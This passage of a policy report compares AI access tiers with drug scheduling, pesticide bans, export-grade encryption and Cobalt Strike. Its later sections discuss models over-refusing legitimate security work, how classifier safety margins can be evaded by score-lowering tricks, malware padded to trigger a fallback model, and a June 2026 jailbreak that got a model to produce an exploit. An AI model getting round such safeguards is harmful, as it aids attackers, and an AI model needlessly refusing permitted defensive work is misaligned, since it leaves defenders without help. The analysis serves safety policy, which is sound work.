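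Bushman and Stack (1996) tested these predictions with warnings about violence on television. People read descriptions of programmes, with or without a warning, and rated how much they wanted to watch. The warnings tended to increase interest in violent programmes, particularly when they came from an authority such as the US Surgeon General. Bijvank and colleagues (2009) asked 310 young people aged 7 to 17 how much they wanted to play invented video games with various age and content labels. Labels that restricted a game to older players, or indicated that it was violent, made it more attractive.

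The effect may depend on age, but the evidence conflicts. Gosselt (2012), in *Litmus Test of the Forbidden Fruit Effect*, describes a 2003 overview by Bushman and Cantor, which found that high age ratings attracted children aged 8 to 17 but might put off younger ones. Bijvank and colleagues found that these ratings also attracted seven-year-olds.

These studies measured what people wanted, and experiments on sugary drinks found much smaller effects on real behaviour than on hypothetical choices. It is also hard to separate reactance from information in these studies. A teenager who likes violent games learns from a violence label that this is his sort of game, and he might choose it for that reason even if he felt no resentment. The word "uncensored" informs people searching for AI models in the same way, and it doesn't forbid anything.

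A label that states facts without telling people what to do should help if attackers are drawn to a model by the prohibition. But if they are drawn by the capability itself, a factual label such as "writes working exploits" would advertise the model to them, whatever its tone.

Warnings meant to prevent crime can also help offenders. Howell and colleagues cite earlier research in which signs reduced dangerous driving and open drug dealing, had no effect on prostitution, and seemed to encourage pickpocketing. The threats in Jones's experiment, which led intruders to type more commands, could be another example. After police shut down the large booter in April 2018, attacks on the Netherlands more than doubled for four weeks. Collier and colleagues interpret this reaction to enforcement, rather than to a warning, as revenge on the Dutch police who had led the operation.

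Forbidding something doesn't reliably make people want it. In Prichard's trial, fewer men entered a pornography site after reading that part of what it involved was illegal, even though young men looking for pornography seem especially likely to show a forbidden-fruit effect. People can also resent a warning and still follow it. Smokers who saw pictures of diseased organs disliked being told what to do, yet more of them tried to quit.

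These cases seem to differ in whether the reader risks anything by ignoring the warning. Nobody gets into trouble for watching a violent film, so the warning only makes it more interesting. A man who thinks he may be about to commit a sexual offence has much more to lose. This explanation is plausible, but it comes from comparing separate studies, none of which tested it directly. It suggests that the label "this model is dangerous" is more likely to attract people than "we review how you use this model".

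### Harmful, illegal or watched

Messages to would-be offenders make at least three claims: that the act hurts someone, that it is illegal, or that someone is watching. Comparing their effects across studies is risky because the studies involve such different people and outcomes.

The moral appeal, which described the act as harmful, was the only one of Jones's three banners that deterred intruders. This is unexpected if the intruders meant to do harm, but perhaps many of them were curious and didn't think of themselves as harming anybody. The same appeal probably wouldn't work on an extortionist.

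Telling people that an act is illegal seems to work best when they don't already know this and haven't started. That fits the results from Prichard's decoy site and the NCA's advertisements. It would also explain why a legal threat had so little effect on people who had just broken into a computer. Howell and colleagues mention research suggesting that hackers often don't know the law, but also that they don't expect anyone to enforce it. A legal warning can tell them what the law is, but it can't change their expectations about enforcement.

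A message about surveillance addresses the second, but it has to be credible. A developer that hosts its own model can truthfully tell users that it keeps their conversations and that staff may read them, and it can back this up by closing accounts. The same notice on an open-weight model would be false, and anyone with the skill to run the model would probably know that.

### Notices to suspected misusers of AI

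None of these experiments tested a notice from an AI service to a suspected misuser, so applying their results to one takes some guesswork. The closest match is reThink, which appeared in response to particular requests on Pornhub and offered users a legitimate alternative, a helpline. The notice GPT-5.5 displays when it flags a chat also responds to a particular request, and the alternative it offers is a link to apply for OpenAI's Trusted Access.

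If AI users respond in the same way, many would stop after one suspicious request, while a small group, which would matter most, would continue however many notices they saw. The users who stopped would make a company's statistics look good, but they would be weak evidence that the notices worked unless the company knew how many would have stopped after a plain refusal.

Unlike the successful warnings, OpenAI's notice invites users to rephrase a request if the flag seems wrong. The warning on Prichard's decoy site told people that the act was illegal and didn't suggest another way to get access. A sterner notice might deter more of the curious users, but it would also reach every honest security researcher whose work triggers the classifier. The panicked calls to Stop It Now show how badly some people take an accusation, including people who may have typed the wrong word.

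A company could measure this trade-off with a trial much like Prichard's. The company would randomly show flagged users a plain refusal, a notice that the request may be illegal, or a notice that staff may review the account. The safeguards would block the request in every group, so the trial wouldn't put anyone at extra risk. The company would count how many people in each group tried to get around the refusal, and how many legitimate users left or complained. With about 135 people in each group, the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one on the decoy site, where the share who went ahead fell from 60% to 43%.

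Someone would also have to review a sample of the accounts by hand, because a drop in repeated requests could come entirely from harmless users. Even then, the company would see only what happened on its own service, so it would count a user who read the notice and then downloaded an uncensored model as a success.

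## How access tiers worked for drugs, pesticides and software

Governments restricted dangerous goods to approved users long before AI developers restricted access to their models. When those rules change, researchers can compare outcomes before and after, or between places that the change affected to different degrees. They call this a natural experiment because nobody assigned the rules at random. Such a study can cover a whole market, including people who switch to something else.

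### Prescription painkillers

A prescription is a kind of access tier in which doctors vet patients and pharmacists check the paperwork. American law restricts some prescription drugs more than others. *U.S. Pharmacist Opinions Regarding the Rescheduling of Hydrocodone Combination Products* explains that Schedule II drugs have an accepted medical use but a high potential for abuse. Patients can't get refills of these drugs and need a new prescription each time. In 2014, the US government moved medicines that combine hydrocodone, an opioid, with another painkiller from Schedule III to the stricter Schedule II.

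After hydrocodone was rescheduled, the share of older patients with early-stage breast cancer who used it fell from about 55% to nearly 40%, according to *Effects of Hydrocodone Rescheduling on Pain Management Practices*. The share using other opioids rose from about 43% to 50%, with the largest increase for tramadol. *Hydrocodone Rescheduling and Opioid Prescribing Disparities in Breast Cancer Patients* reports that hydrocodone use was already declining before the change, and that the switch to other opioids was brief.

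The rule seems to have mattered less for other groups of patients. Grasso, Dezman and colleagues (2016), in *The Decline in Hydrocodone/Acetaminophen Prescriptions in Emergency Departments*, found that prescriptions in American veterans' hospitals peaked at 8.7% of emergency visits in 2011, three years before the rule, and had fallen to 5.6% by early 2015. *Impact of Hydrocodone Rescheduling on Pharmaceutical Pain Management* reports no significant immediate change among lung cancer patients near the end of life, perhaps because doctors didn't mind extra paperwork for dying patients.

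These studies all counted legal prescriptions, so they can't show whether fewer pills reached people without a prescription. Fewer prescriptions leave fewer pills to steal or sell. But scarcity also raises the street price, which gives patients more reason to sell their pills.

Many people got OxyContin, a brand of the opioid oxycodone, without a prescription even though it was in Schedule II. In a 2007 study of 27,816 people entering addiction treatment, 78% of those who had used OxyContin said nobody had prescribed it to them for a medical reason, according to *Opioids and Chronic Pain*. The study covered only people entering treatment, so this doesn't mean that 78% of all OxyContin was diverted. Part of the wider problem was "pill mills", clinics that supplied opioids with little medical supervision. Stricter checks on patients' paperwork would have done little to fix this, because the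 clinics responsible for controlling access were failing to do so. Anthropic takes a similar but smaller risk when it lets an approved organisation choose which of its staff use the Red Team tier.

### OxyContin and the shift to heroin

In August 2010, Purdue Pharma, the maker of OxyContin, introduced a version of the pill that was hard to crush or dissolve. *OxyContin reformulation and drug-related-arrest rates, property-related crimes, child maltreatment* describes how easily people could abuse the original by chewing it, or by crushing it to snort or inject. Purdue changed the pill but not the rules about who could get it. An AI developer would do something similar if it replaced a permissive variant with a safeguarded one for every customer.

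The new OxyContin pill reduced the kinds of abuse it was designed to prevent. *Protocol*, the published plan for a study of overdoses on the drug, cites evidence that abuse fell and then levelled off. People could still swallow too many pills, and some still managed to snort or inject them.

Many others seem to have moved to heroin. Cicero and colleagues surveyed patients entering treatment for opioid dependence between July 2009 and March 2012, and *2013 Update in addiction medicine for the generalist* reports that the share using heroin rose after the new pill arrived. Comparisons between states provide stronger evidence. *Opioids and Chronic Pain* cites research that found heroin deaths rose most where OxyContin misuse had been most common.

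The switch to heroin may have had other causes. Heroin became cheaper, purer and more plentiful in the same years, according to *The Opioid/Overdose Crisis as a Dialectics of Pain, Despair, and One-Sided Struggle*. *The effects of opioid policy changes on transitions from prescription opioids* calls the evidence mixed and cites studies that date the switch to before 2010. A national fall in heroin prices doesn't easily explain why the states with the most OxyContin misuse fared worst, though it could if dealers expanded into those states first. The new pill probably pushed some people to heroin, but nobody knows how many.

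The reformulation could therefore work as designed and still do harm. *Comparing the effects of decreasing prescription opioid shipments*, a study of West Virginia, describes measures like this one as largely successful against prescription opioid overdoses, but warns that they may have diverted people with untreated addictions to heroin and fentanyl. The possible benefit was also limited. In Canada, where a proposal to require such reformulations was contested, most opioid deaths did not involve snorting or injecting pills meant for swallowing, according to *Reframing the Overdose Crisis*.

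Heroin is a substitute that does more harm than the restricted product, so *s* is greater than 1 in the formula for surviving harm. With 5% of malicious applicants admitted and 10% of the rest getting the product by diversion, a substitute 20% more harmful would raise total harm by about 17%. An uncensored AI model run at home may be weaker than Mythos, but nobody monitors it, so a user who moves to one could be harder to stop.

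### Drug ingredients

Governments also restrict precursors, the chemicals used to make illegal drugs. *The Identification of Precursor Regulation Impact on the Methamphetamine Market* examines such rules in the Czech Republic, where small producers had long made much of the methamphetamine. The rules did not clearly reduce non-fatal poisonings or arrests, but organised crime groups and foreign nationals became more involved in selling the drug and its ingredients.

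Small producers presumably relied on ingredients they could buy locally, while criminal groups could import them. The rules seem to have changed who supplied the drug more than how much people used, although use might have grown faster without the rules. An AI access tier could have a similar effect if it stopped amateurs from sharing passwords and left the trade to professional resellers, who already run thousands of accounts at once.

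### Guarding pesticides or removing them

Pesticides are a common means of suicide in rural Asia, where many families keep them at home and many people who take them act on impulse. Farmers still need to control pests. A government can ban the most dangerous products, restrict who buys them, or help families lock them up.

An occupational licence is the closest of these to a vetted AI tier. *Association Between Means Restriction of Poison and Method-Specific Suicide Rates* (Lim, Buckley and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 62 studies from 26 countries and found that pesticide suicides fell more often after bans than after licensing. Britain began requiring a licence for one concentrated weedkiller in 1972, but suicides involving it rose from between 5 and 10 in 1971 to 30 in 1977. Ireland introduced a similar licence in 1975, and such suicides rose from 7 in 1974 to 13 in 1976. These figures don't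 show that licences failed, because the numbers are small and deaths might have risen even more without licences.

Finland had better results after it began licensing buyers of a toxic insecticide in 1960. By 1973, the rate of suicides using that product had fallen by about four-fifths. Lim and colleagues also compared the years just before and after other restrictions. The table gives the rate after each restriction as a multiple of the rate before it, so 1 means no change.

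| Restriction | Suicides with the restricted product | Suicides by other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Finland: licence for an insecticide, 1960 | 0.37 | 1.01 |
| South Korea: ban on a weedkiller, 2011–2012 | 0.51 | 0.93 |
| Japan: barbiturates moved to prescription only, 1961 | 0.22 | 0.86 |
| Denmark: limits on prescribing an opioid painkiller, 1986 | 0.88 (all painkillers) | 0.87 |
| England and Wales: withdrawal of the same painkiller, 2005–2007 | 0.04 | 0.92 |

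In the two rows about the same painkiller, withdrawal seems to have worked better than restriction. But the Danish figure covers all painkillers, so it could hide a large fall in deaths from the one that Denmark restricted. Restriction can also be followed by a large fall in deaths, as it was when Japan required prescriptions for barbiturates, a class of sedatives. Newer sedatives, which met patients' needs with much less danger in overdose, later became the most common ones.

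Lim and colleagues found little sign that people switched to other methods. If every suicide prevented by a restriction had led to one by another method, a graph of the changes in suicides by the restricted method and by other methods would have had a slope of −1. Across 29 restrictions, the slope was −0.06, close to no relationship. Other methods became more common in eight countries after they removed carbon monoxide from household gas, which the researchers attribute to wider trends such as rising car ownership. Because these are before-and-after comparisons, such trends could just as easily make a restriction look more effective than it was.

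Locked storage has been tested much more rigorously. Pearson, Metcalfe and colleagues (2017), in *Effectiveness of household lockable pesticide storage to reduce pesticide self-poisoning*, randomly assigned 180 villages in Sri Lanka to receive lockable containers or continue as before. About 224,000 people took part. The researchers gave out 20,457 containers, which they had designed with farmers over four years of pilot work, and checked that families had installed them.

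Over the next three years, hospitals and coroners recorded 611 cases of pesticide self-poisoning in the villages with containers and 641 in the others. After adjustment, the rate was 7% lower in the villages with containers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The result is compatible with anything from a 20% reduction to an 8% increase, so it rules out a large benefit but not a small one.

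This probably didn't happen only because people stopped using the locks. After three years, 53% of the households surveyed in the villages with containers were locking pesticides away at least sometimes, compared with 5% in the other villages. Only 61% of the households in the container villages were storing pesticides at all, so about seven in eight of those were locking them away at least sometimes. The containers also worked no better in the first year than in the third.

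Locking up pesticides at home also doesn't keep them from everyone at risk. Someone at risk may hold the key or know where the family hides it. Others buy pesticide for a suicide attempt, and locked storage at home can't prevent that. According to *Gatekeeper training for vendors to reduce pesticide self-poisoning in rural South Asia*, data from South Asia indicate that 30% to 50% of people who die by pesticide suicide bought the product shortly beforehand.

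Shopkeepers might be able to spot customers at high risk of self-poisoning. About 72% of these customers were drunk, weren't farmers, or both, which a seller in a small place may well notice. *Vendor-based restrictions on pesticide sales to prevent pesticide self-poisoning* reports that 28 sellers' scores for knowledge and attitudes rose by 23% after two hours of training. This doesn't show that the sellers turned away the right people or saved lives. AI developers have a harder job than pesticide sellers because a skilled impostor can look exactly like a legitimate customer.

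Lockers may still help as part of a wider programme. *Implementation of an integrated community based suicide prevention programme* (2025) describes a trial in 116 villages in Gujarat, India, that combined lockers with training for health workers and support for young people. Suicide deaths fell, but attempts did not fall significantly. It is unknown how much of the benefit came from the lockers.

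### What happened after Sri Lanka's bans

Between 2008 and 2011, Sri Lanka phased out three of its most dangerous pesticides by cutting import limits by a third each year. *Suicide prevention through means restriction* (Knipe, Chang and colleagues, 2017) found that pesticide suicides fell from 8.5 to 4.2 per 100,000 people between 2011 and 2015, while suicides by other methods barely changed, from 9.9 to 10.1. The overall suicide rate fell by 21%. Rice yields rose over the longer period the researchers studied, so the bans don't seem to have hurt the main crop.

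More people switched to other methods than those rates suggest. In 2015 there were 937 fewer pesticide suicides than earlier trends predicted, but 394 more suicides by other methods, which offset about two-fifths of the reduction. A separate calculation for all methods combined gives a net reduction of 495 deaths. That is still a large benefit, but counting only pesticide deaths makes it look almost twice as large.

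Noghrehchi, Dawson and colleagues (2024), in *Restrictions on Pesticides and Deliberate Self-Poisoning in Sri Lanka*, studied 79,780 self-poisoning patients at ten hospitals between 2002 and 2019. After Sri Lanka's pesticide bans, the share of patients who had taken pesticides fell by 18%, and the death rate among them fell by 67%. Medicines, which are much less likely to kill, rose from 23% of cases before the bans to half in the last five years of the study. The study had no comparison group, and medicines may have become easier to get regardless of the bans.

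Sri Lanka then banned four milder pesticides, for reasons unrelated to poisoning. Self-poisonings didn't fall, and the death rate among patients poisoned by pesticides roughly doubled, although it stayed below its level before the first bans. Noghrehchi and colleagues suggest that people turned to more toxic products still on sale. The later data are less certain because several hospitals stopped recruiting patients, but the result suggests that restricting less dangerous products can do harm. Similarly, if an AI developer blocked routine searches for software flaws, some users would move to uncensored models that will also write exploits.

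Banning the worst pesticides removed the hazard from every home and shop, while locked containers left it there and relied on thousands of families to keep them locked every day. Fable is more like the locked container, because the public model still has the hazardous capability and classifiers are meant to block its misuse. A public model that had never learned to write exploits would be more like a milder pesticide. A jailbreak could not unlock that ability, but the model might be worse at harmless work that needs the same skills.

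This comparison has limits. The containers depended on families remembering to use them, while a classifier checks every request automatically. But many people who poison themselves with pesticides act on impulse, so a short delay or a less toxic product can save a life. An attacker who has planned for months will look much harder for a substitute, so a ban would probably prevent a smaller share of the intended harm.

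### Export-grade encryption

In the 1990s, the US government treated strong encryption as a military technology and restricted its export. American companies therefore made two versions of some software, a strong one for use in the United States and a weak, "export-grade" one for most foreign customers. In web browsers, the weak version used 40-bit keys and the strong one 128-bit keys. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, few enough for a computer to try them all, and every extra bit doubles that number.

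Strong encryption spread anyway. The American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, in 1991, and copies soon appeared abroad. The government investigated him for three years and then dropped the case. Supporters also published the code as a book, which was legal to export, and volunteers in Europe scanned it back into a computer. Programmers outside the United States could also write their own strong encryption, because the mathematics was public.

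Anyone abroad who badly wanted strong encryption could get it, and the people left with the weak version were mostly those who used whatever came with their browser. The rules may still have helped American intelligence agencies, since many of their targets presumably used the default settings. It is hard for outsiders to judge that benefit because the agencies had good reason to keep it secret.

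The government largely lifted the restrictions in 2000, but many servers continued to support export-grade connections. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2015) described Logjam, an attack that exploited this. When two computers set up a secure connection, they first agree on which method to use. An attacker between them could alter their messages so that the server used the old export-grade method, even if both computers supported a stronger one.

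In 2015, researchers could break that method, which relied on a 512-bit prime number. Most of the hard computation depended only on the prime, and many servers used the same one, so an attacker could do one large calculation and then break many connections quickly. After doing that calculation for the most common prime, the researchers could attack connections to 80% of the web servers that still supported the export-grade method.

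Two months earlier, another attack, FREAK, had exploited export-grade keys in RSA, a different encryption method, as the security blogger Peter Bassill explains. Such attacks could harm Americans using modern browsers, whose encryption the export rules were never meant to weaken. In slides from a later talk, Bhargavan warned that obsolete cryptography can still cause harm decades later.

Attackers could also exploit a weaker AI variant against legitimate users. If a defender asks Fable to analyse a malicious program, the program's author could fill it with text designed to trigger the classifiers, so that a weaker model takes over. Fable at least tells the user about the switch, whereas Logjam's victims did not know their connection had become weaker. Developers could reduce the risk by giving verified defenders a variant without the switch and by retiring old variants promptly.

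### Cobalt Strike

Cobalt Strike is a program that security testers use to imitate an attacker inside a network. Its developer, Fortra, sells it to vetted customers, much as Anthropic does with Mythos, but Fortra's customers receive a copy of the software. Europol, the European Union's police agency, said that criminals stole older versions and made "cracked" copies, which work without a licence (quoted in Security Affairs, *Operation Morpheus took down 593 Cobalt Strike servers used by threat actors*). Investigators have linked unlicensed copies to Ryuk, Trickbot and Conti, malware used in some of the most damaging cyberattacks of recent years.

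Vetting new buyers could not stop people using the cracked copies. In April 2023, Fortra, Microsoft and a health industry security group began joint legal and technical action against those copies. Microsoft's *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools* (2023) calls the operation broader and more complex than the company's earlier ones, which disrupted the servers controlling a particular family of malicious software.

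Police joined in with a week of action in June 2024. According to the National Crime Agency, they targeted 690 instances of the software at 129 internet service providers in 27 countries, and 593 of these were offline by the end of the week. Police took down some servers themselves and, according to Europol, gave service providers the addresses of others to disable.

After two years of a takedown campaign, the number of unauthorised copies of Cobalt Strike seen in use had fallen by 80%, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Number of Unauthorized Cobalt Strike Copies Plummets 80%*. ITPro's *Cobalt Strike abusers have been dealt a hammer blow* reports that the campaign also shut down more than 200 malicious web domains. TechTarget's *Cobalt Strike abuse drops 80% following takedown campaign* attributes the 80% figure to a blog post by two employees of Fortra, which makes Cobalt Strike. Fortra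 has good access to the data and an obvious interest in showing that criminals no longer use its product.

Even if the figure is accurate, it counts only the copies that investigators could see. It would also fall if criminals hid their copies better or switched to other attack tools, some of which are free. The number of successful break-ins would measure the benefit better, but it depends on much besides Cobalt Strike.

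The campaign still shows that a leaked program can sometimes be controlled. A criminal who uses Cobalt Strike needs a server that his victims' computers can contact, and investigators can scan the internet for such servers and ask the hosting companies to shut them down. But someone can use a leaked AI model to write an exploit on a private computer that can't be reached from outside, and investigators might see only the attack that follows.

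### What the successful restrictions had in common

The restrictions with the best results mostly applied to physical goods that people use up. A thief who empties a stolen bottle of pesticide needs another one, but a copied file never runs out, so one leak can supply everybody, as happened with PGP and LLaMA. Access to a hosted AI model is more like the pesticide, because each answer uses the developer's computers and a reseller can sell access only while the account stays open. However, any output the user already has, such as a working exploit, can still be copied without limit.

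Restrictions are also easier to enforce when the goods pass through a few places where someone can count and stop them. Sri Lanka could enforce its bans by limiting imports, without visiting farms, while the storage trial depended on thousands of households. The developer of a hosted model is even better placed than a customs officer, because it handles every request. But pill mills show that a central record is of limited use when misuse looks like ordinary business, and there may be no record when a model runs on a computer the developer doesn't control.

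Hosting does not improve the third condition, the lack of a good substitute for the harmful use. Sri Lanka's pesticide restrictions worked because many people turned to something less deadly, while some OxyContin users turned to heroin. AI developers cannot control what others release, and a leading open-weight model can catch up with a restricted one in hacking skills within months. Developers have more control over the substitutes for legitimate users. If a hospital can have its software checked by a defensive product that never shows it an exploit, it has less reason to seek the permissive variant, which leaves fewer accounts with that access for attackers to steal.

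## What tiered access gives and costs legitimate users

Vetted defenders can use a permissive variant to find software flaws before attackers do. Anthropic and OpenAI have reported that their restricted models found many flaws, but people have fixed far fewer, and the companies did much of the searching.

### Flaws found and flaws fixed

The table gives the main counts. The first two rows come from Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update on the programme's first weeks, and the other two from Help Net Security and ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026).

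| Who searched | Flaws reported | Who checked them | Repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 50 Glasswing partners, by 22 May | More than 10,000 of high or critical severity | The partners | Anthropic gave no total |
| Anthropic, in open-source software, by 22 May | 6,202 of high or critical severity, by the model's estimate | Mostly outside security firms, for 1,752 of them | 75 of the 530 reported to maintainers |
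| OpenAI, in Firefox, by November | 81 of high severity | Mozilla | Mozilla has fixed many |
| OpenAI, in the Linux kernel, by November | 948 with a working exploit | OpenAI | Still in progress |

The partners' total is the hardest to check, because Anthropic is withholding most details until users have installed the patches. Cloudflare, which runs network services for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, and its team thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers. Some partners were also releasing more patches. A release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many as usual.

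Outsiders have checked more of the open-source results. Of the 1,752 reported flaws that reviewers examined, 90.6% were real, but only 62.4% were as serious as the model had rated them. If that second share holds for all 6,202 reported flaws, nearly 3,900 of them are serious.

By late May, maintainers had repaired only 14% of the serious flaws reported to them. Many of the reports were recent, and Anthropic may have missed some repairs. But maintainers of open-source software are often volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write patches. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, counts 97 confirmed repairs out of 1,596 reported flaws of all severities.

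Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, checked Anthropic's public ledger about five months after Glasswing began. He works for VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws. Anthropic claimed 26,153 findings, of which 2,736 were in the ledger and 202 were marked as fixed. Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 fixes, and Garrity could not reconcile the two figures. The number of fixes had at least doubled since May, but even 421 is only about 15% of the number of flaws in the ledger.

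Garrity also doubts Anthropic's claim that 91.4% of its findings are real, because the ledger contains more withdrawn or duplicate findings (247) than fixed ones. This is weak evidence, since withdrawing a mistaken report takes much less time than repairing a flaw. The 247 entries are 9% of the ledger, which would fit Anthropic's claim if all the others proved real, but most of the others are still unresolved. His comparison of severity ratings is more persuasive. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way.

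News reports disagree about whether all the flaws found by OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber had been patched. The Vanguard USA, citing CyberScoop, reports that the software's owners had patched them all. ETV Bharat reports that OpenAI had disclosed 304 critical findings with candidate patches and that work on other fixes continued, which seems more likely so soon after the search. Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?* adds that 588 of the 948 Linux flaws were previously unknown, so more than a third were already known.

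### What the public version might have found

These counts do not show how many of the flaws a public model would have found. In three weeks, Claude Security customers patched over 2,100 flaws using Opus 4.7, a public model at the time. That is many more than the 75 serious open-source flaws repaired after Anthropic's reports, although some of the customers' flaws may have been minor. Anthropic explains that the customers were fixing their own code and didn't have to wait for volunteers. So the number of repairs may depend more on who owns the code than on which model finds the flaws.

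The security writer Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, rejects the claim that Mythos finds flaws better than other models, and criticises Anthropic for asking people to trust its figures without the details. Mozilla found ten times as many flaws with Mythos as with Opus 4.6, which suggests Mythos is better, but the comparison involved different versions of Firefox and perhaps different amounts of effort. Garrity found 18 flaws in the ledger that had been patched before Anthropic reported them, so other people were independently finding at least some of the same flaws.

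In one of OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Cyber built exploits for 948 Linux flaws, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol using the same testing system, but Sol belongs to an older generation. In another, which involved attacking websites, GPT-6 Cyber found 40.3% of the flaws. GPT-6 Astra, the general model of the same generation, found 32%, about four-fifths as many, although the public safeguards might reduce its share.

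The permissive variant has a clearer advantage in building exploits, which Astra refuses to do even in Daybreak Blue. A working exploit can help a defender by proving that a flaw is real and showing how serious it is. Maintainers who receive more reports than they can handle need that proof to decide what to fix first.

Much of the benefit didn't require an access tier for outsiders. Anthropic scanned the open-source projects itself, and OpenAI's researchers found the Firefox and Linux flaws. A developer could do this work without giving anyone else the permissive variant. The Vanguard USA, citing TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI's Linux search cost $1.2 million, or about $1,270 for each working exploit. A large AI company could afford that for a few important projects, but probably not for every hospital and water company.

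Outside users can also work on code and systems that the developer never sees. Cloudflare's bugs were in its own systems, and a bank in Glasswing used Mythos Preview to help stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million. Jared Atkinson of the security firm SpecterOps told OpenAI that GPT-5.6-Cyber took less than a day to finish work that earlier models hadn't solved after weeks of intermittent effort. OpenAI chose to publish this praise, so it shows what the model can do for a skilled customer but doesn't establish typical results.

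### Who bears the false positives

Fable 5's safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions at launch, but the rate could be much higher for security and biology professionals. Anthropic has not published separate figures for each profession, so the rates in this example are invented. If 3% of sessions involved professional security or biology work, and the safeguards triggered in 90% of those but only 1% of the others, the average would be 3.7%, even though the professionals could hardly use the model for their work.

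Some of these false positives are deliberate. Anthropic's classifiers block clearly dangerous requests and ambiguous ones that could help with either attack or defence. They also block some requests that are probably harmless, which Anthropic calls the safety margin. It made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

Suppose a classifier scores each request for danger from 0 to 100, and every harmful request scores at least 70. If the classifier blocks scores of 70 and above, an attacker whose trick lowers the score by 20 points can get through any harmful request that originally scored below 90. If it blocks scores of 40 and above, the same trick gets no harmful requests through. But the classifier also blocks every harmless request that scores from 40 to 69, and most of those come from people whose work resembles an attack.

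A developer can reduce false positives by narrowing the margin and accepting more risk, or by training a classifier that better distinguishes harmless requests. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes an attempt at the second approach. Anthropic blocked almost all biology queries at launch because waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months. It then rewrote the classifier's rules with expert advice and retrained it on new data. After the change on 7 August, Fable passed about 85% fewer biology requests to a weaker model in Anthropic's tests.

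The change mainly helped doctors doing clinical work and people with everyday questions, such as patients trying to understand a lab result. Fable still sent requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5, and Anthropic said Fable wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. The 85% reduction may have made almost no difference to a virologist.

Blocking help with dangerous biology also blocks some medical work, since scientists who make a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against. But Anthropic says Fable 5 could give someone developing a biological weapon help that they couldn't find elsewhere. If that is right, blocking some legitimate work as a precaution is easier to justify in biology than in cybersecurity, where attackers have more alternatives to the model. Anthropic has since introduced a programme that gives verified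 life scientists more permissive safeguards.

In cybersecurity, Anthropic reported that Fable 5.1 produced 60% fewer false positives than before, partly because it no longer blocked searches for software flaws.

### What defenders say about refusals

Nobody appears to have published an independent survey of how often AI models refuse legitimate security work. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* reports that many defenders faced high refusal rates across the leading models, but gives no figures. OpenAI acknowledges that its safeguards can block legitimate defence. It also says security researchers complained of persistent refusals from GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model meant for them.

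GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of the advanced offensive requests in OpenAI's test. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* treats that figure as a measure of how often the model helps people analyse code or look for flaws, but the test didn't cover that ordinary work. TechRadar says it couldn't independently verify OpenAI's figures.

Security researchers complain that Daybreak Blue leaves them worse off than attackers, according to a TechCrunch report relayed by The Vanguard USA. OpenAI's own 2.0% completion rate for advanced offensive work in Blue gives the complaint some support. A defender who needs to prove that a flaw is exploitable has to get access to Red or use another model. But a more permissive Blue would also help any impostor who had passed its checks, so the complaint doesn't show that Blue should allow this work.

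A fair survey would give the same ordinary tasks to a sample of working defenders and record how often each model refused, how long the defenders took to find another way, and whether they gave up. A refusal that delays a defender by a minute is much less serious than one that leaves a hospital's network unrepaired, but both count as one false positive.

### The June 2026 suspension

In June 2026, every Fable user lost access to the model for almost three weeks because of a dispute over one safeguard bypass. Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Researchers at Amazon, which provides cloud computing to Anthropic, found a way to prompt Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to produce code showing how to exploit the flaw. The US government learned of their report and applied export controls to both models on 12 June.

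The order took effect immediately and required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals, including those living in the United States, from using the models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, including the Americans whom the order allowed to use them.

Anthropic then tested other models on the same task. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, found the same flaws as Fable. Every model Anthropic tried could produce the exploit demonstration, even Haiku 4.5, a small and much weaker Claude model. Anthropic concluded that the bypass reached only the safety margin and exposed no ability unique to Mythos.

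Anthropic had an interest in that conclusion, but it named the models, which makes the claim easier for others to check. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reports that Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of the Amazon research and told reporters that almost nobody in the cybersecurity industry saw a factual basis for the government's action. The government may have had worries it didn't publish, and on 12 June it could not have known how far the method would go. But once tests showed that weaker models could do the same work, keeping Fable offline prevented very little harm.

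Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the Amazon method in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Fable passed these requests to Opus 4.8, one of the models that had easily found the same flaws. On Anthropic's own evidence, the change therefore did little to stop anyone from finding those flaws, and it gave many programmers a weaker model for ordinary work. It may have done more to persuade the government to lift the order.

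The government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to some US organisations on 26 June. It lifted the controls on Fable on 30 June, and Fable returned on 1 July. For several days, a few approved customers could use Mythos 5, the permissive variant, while the public couldn't use Fable, the safer one. This makes sense if the government's main concern was who could use the models, but people who wanted Fable for translation or accounting waited longest.

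The order also created a tier based on nationality, which Anthropic couldn't enforce because it had never collected users' nationalities. If every user had to show a passport, a similar order could exclude foreigners without affecting Americans' access. Fewer people would lose access, but millions with no interest in hazardous work would have to hand over identity documents.

### Customers the government approved

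OpenAI avoided a similar ban on GPT-5.6 Sol by agreeing to restrict it at the Trump administration's request. On 26 June, the company said that only customers the administration had approved could use the model. There were about 20, and OpenAI didn't name any. OpenAI agreed to the restriction even though it had judged that Sol was better at helping people find and fix flaws than at carrying out attacks, and that the model did not cross the company's risk threshold.

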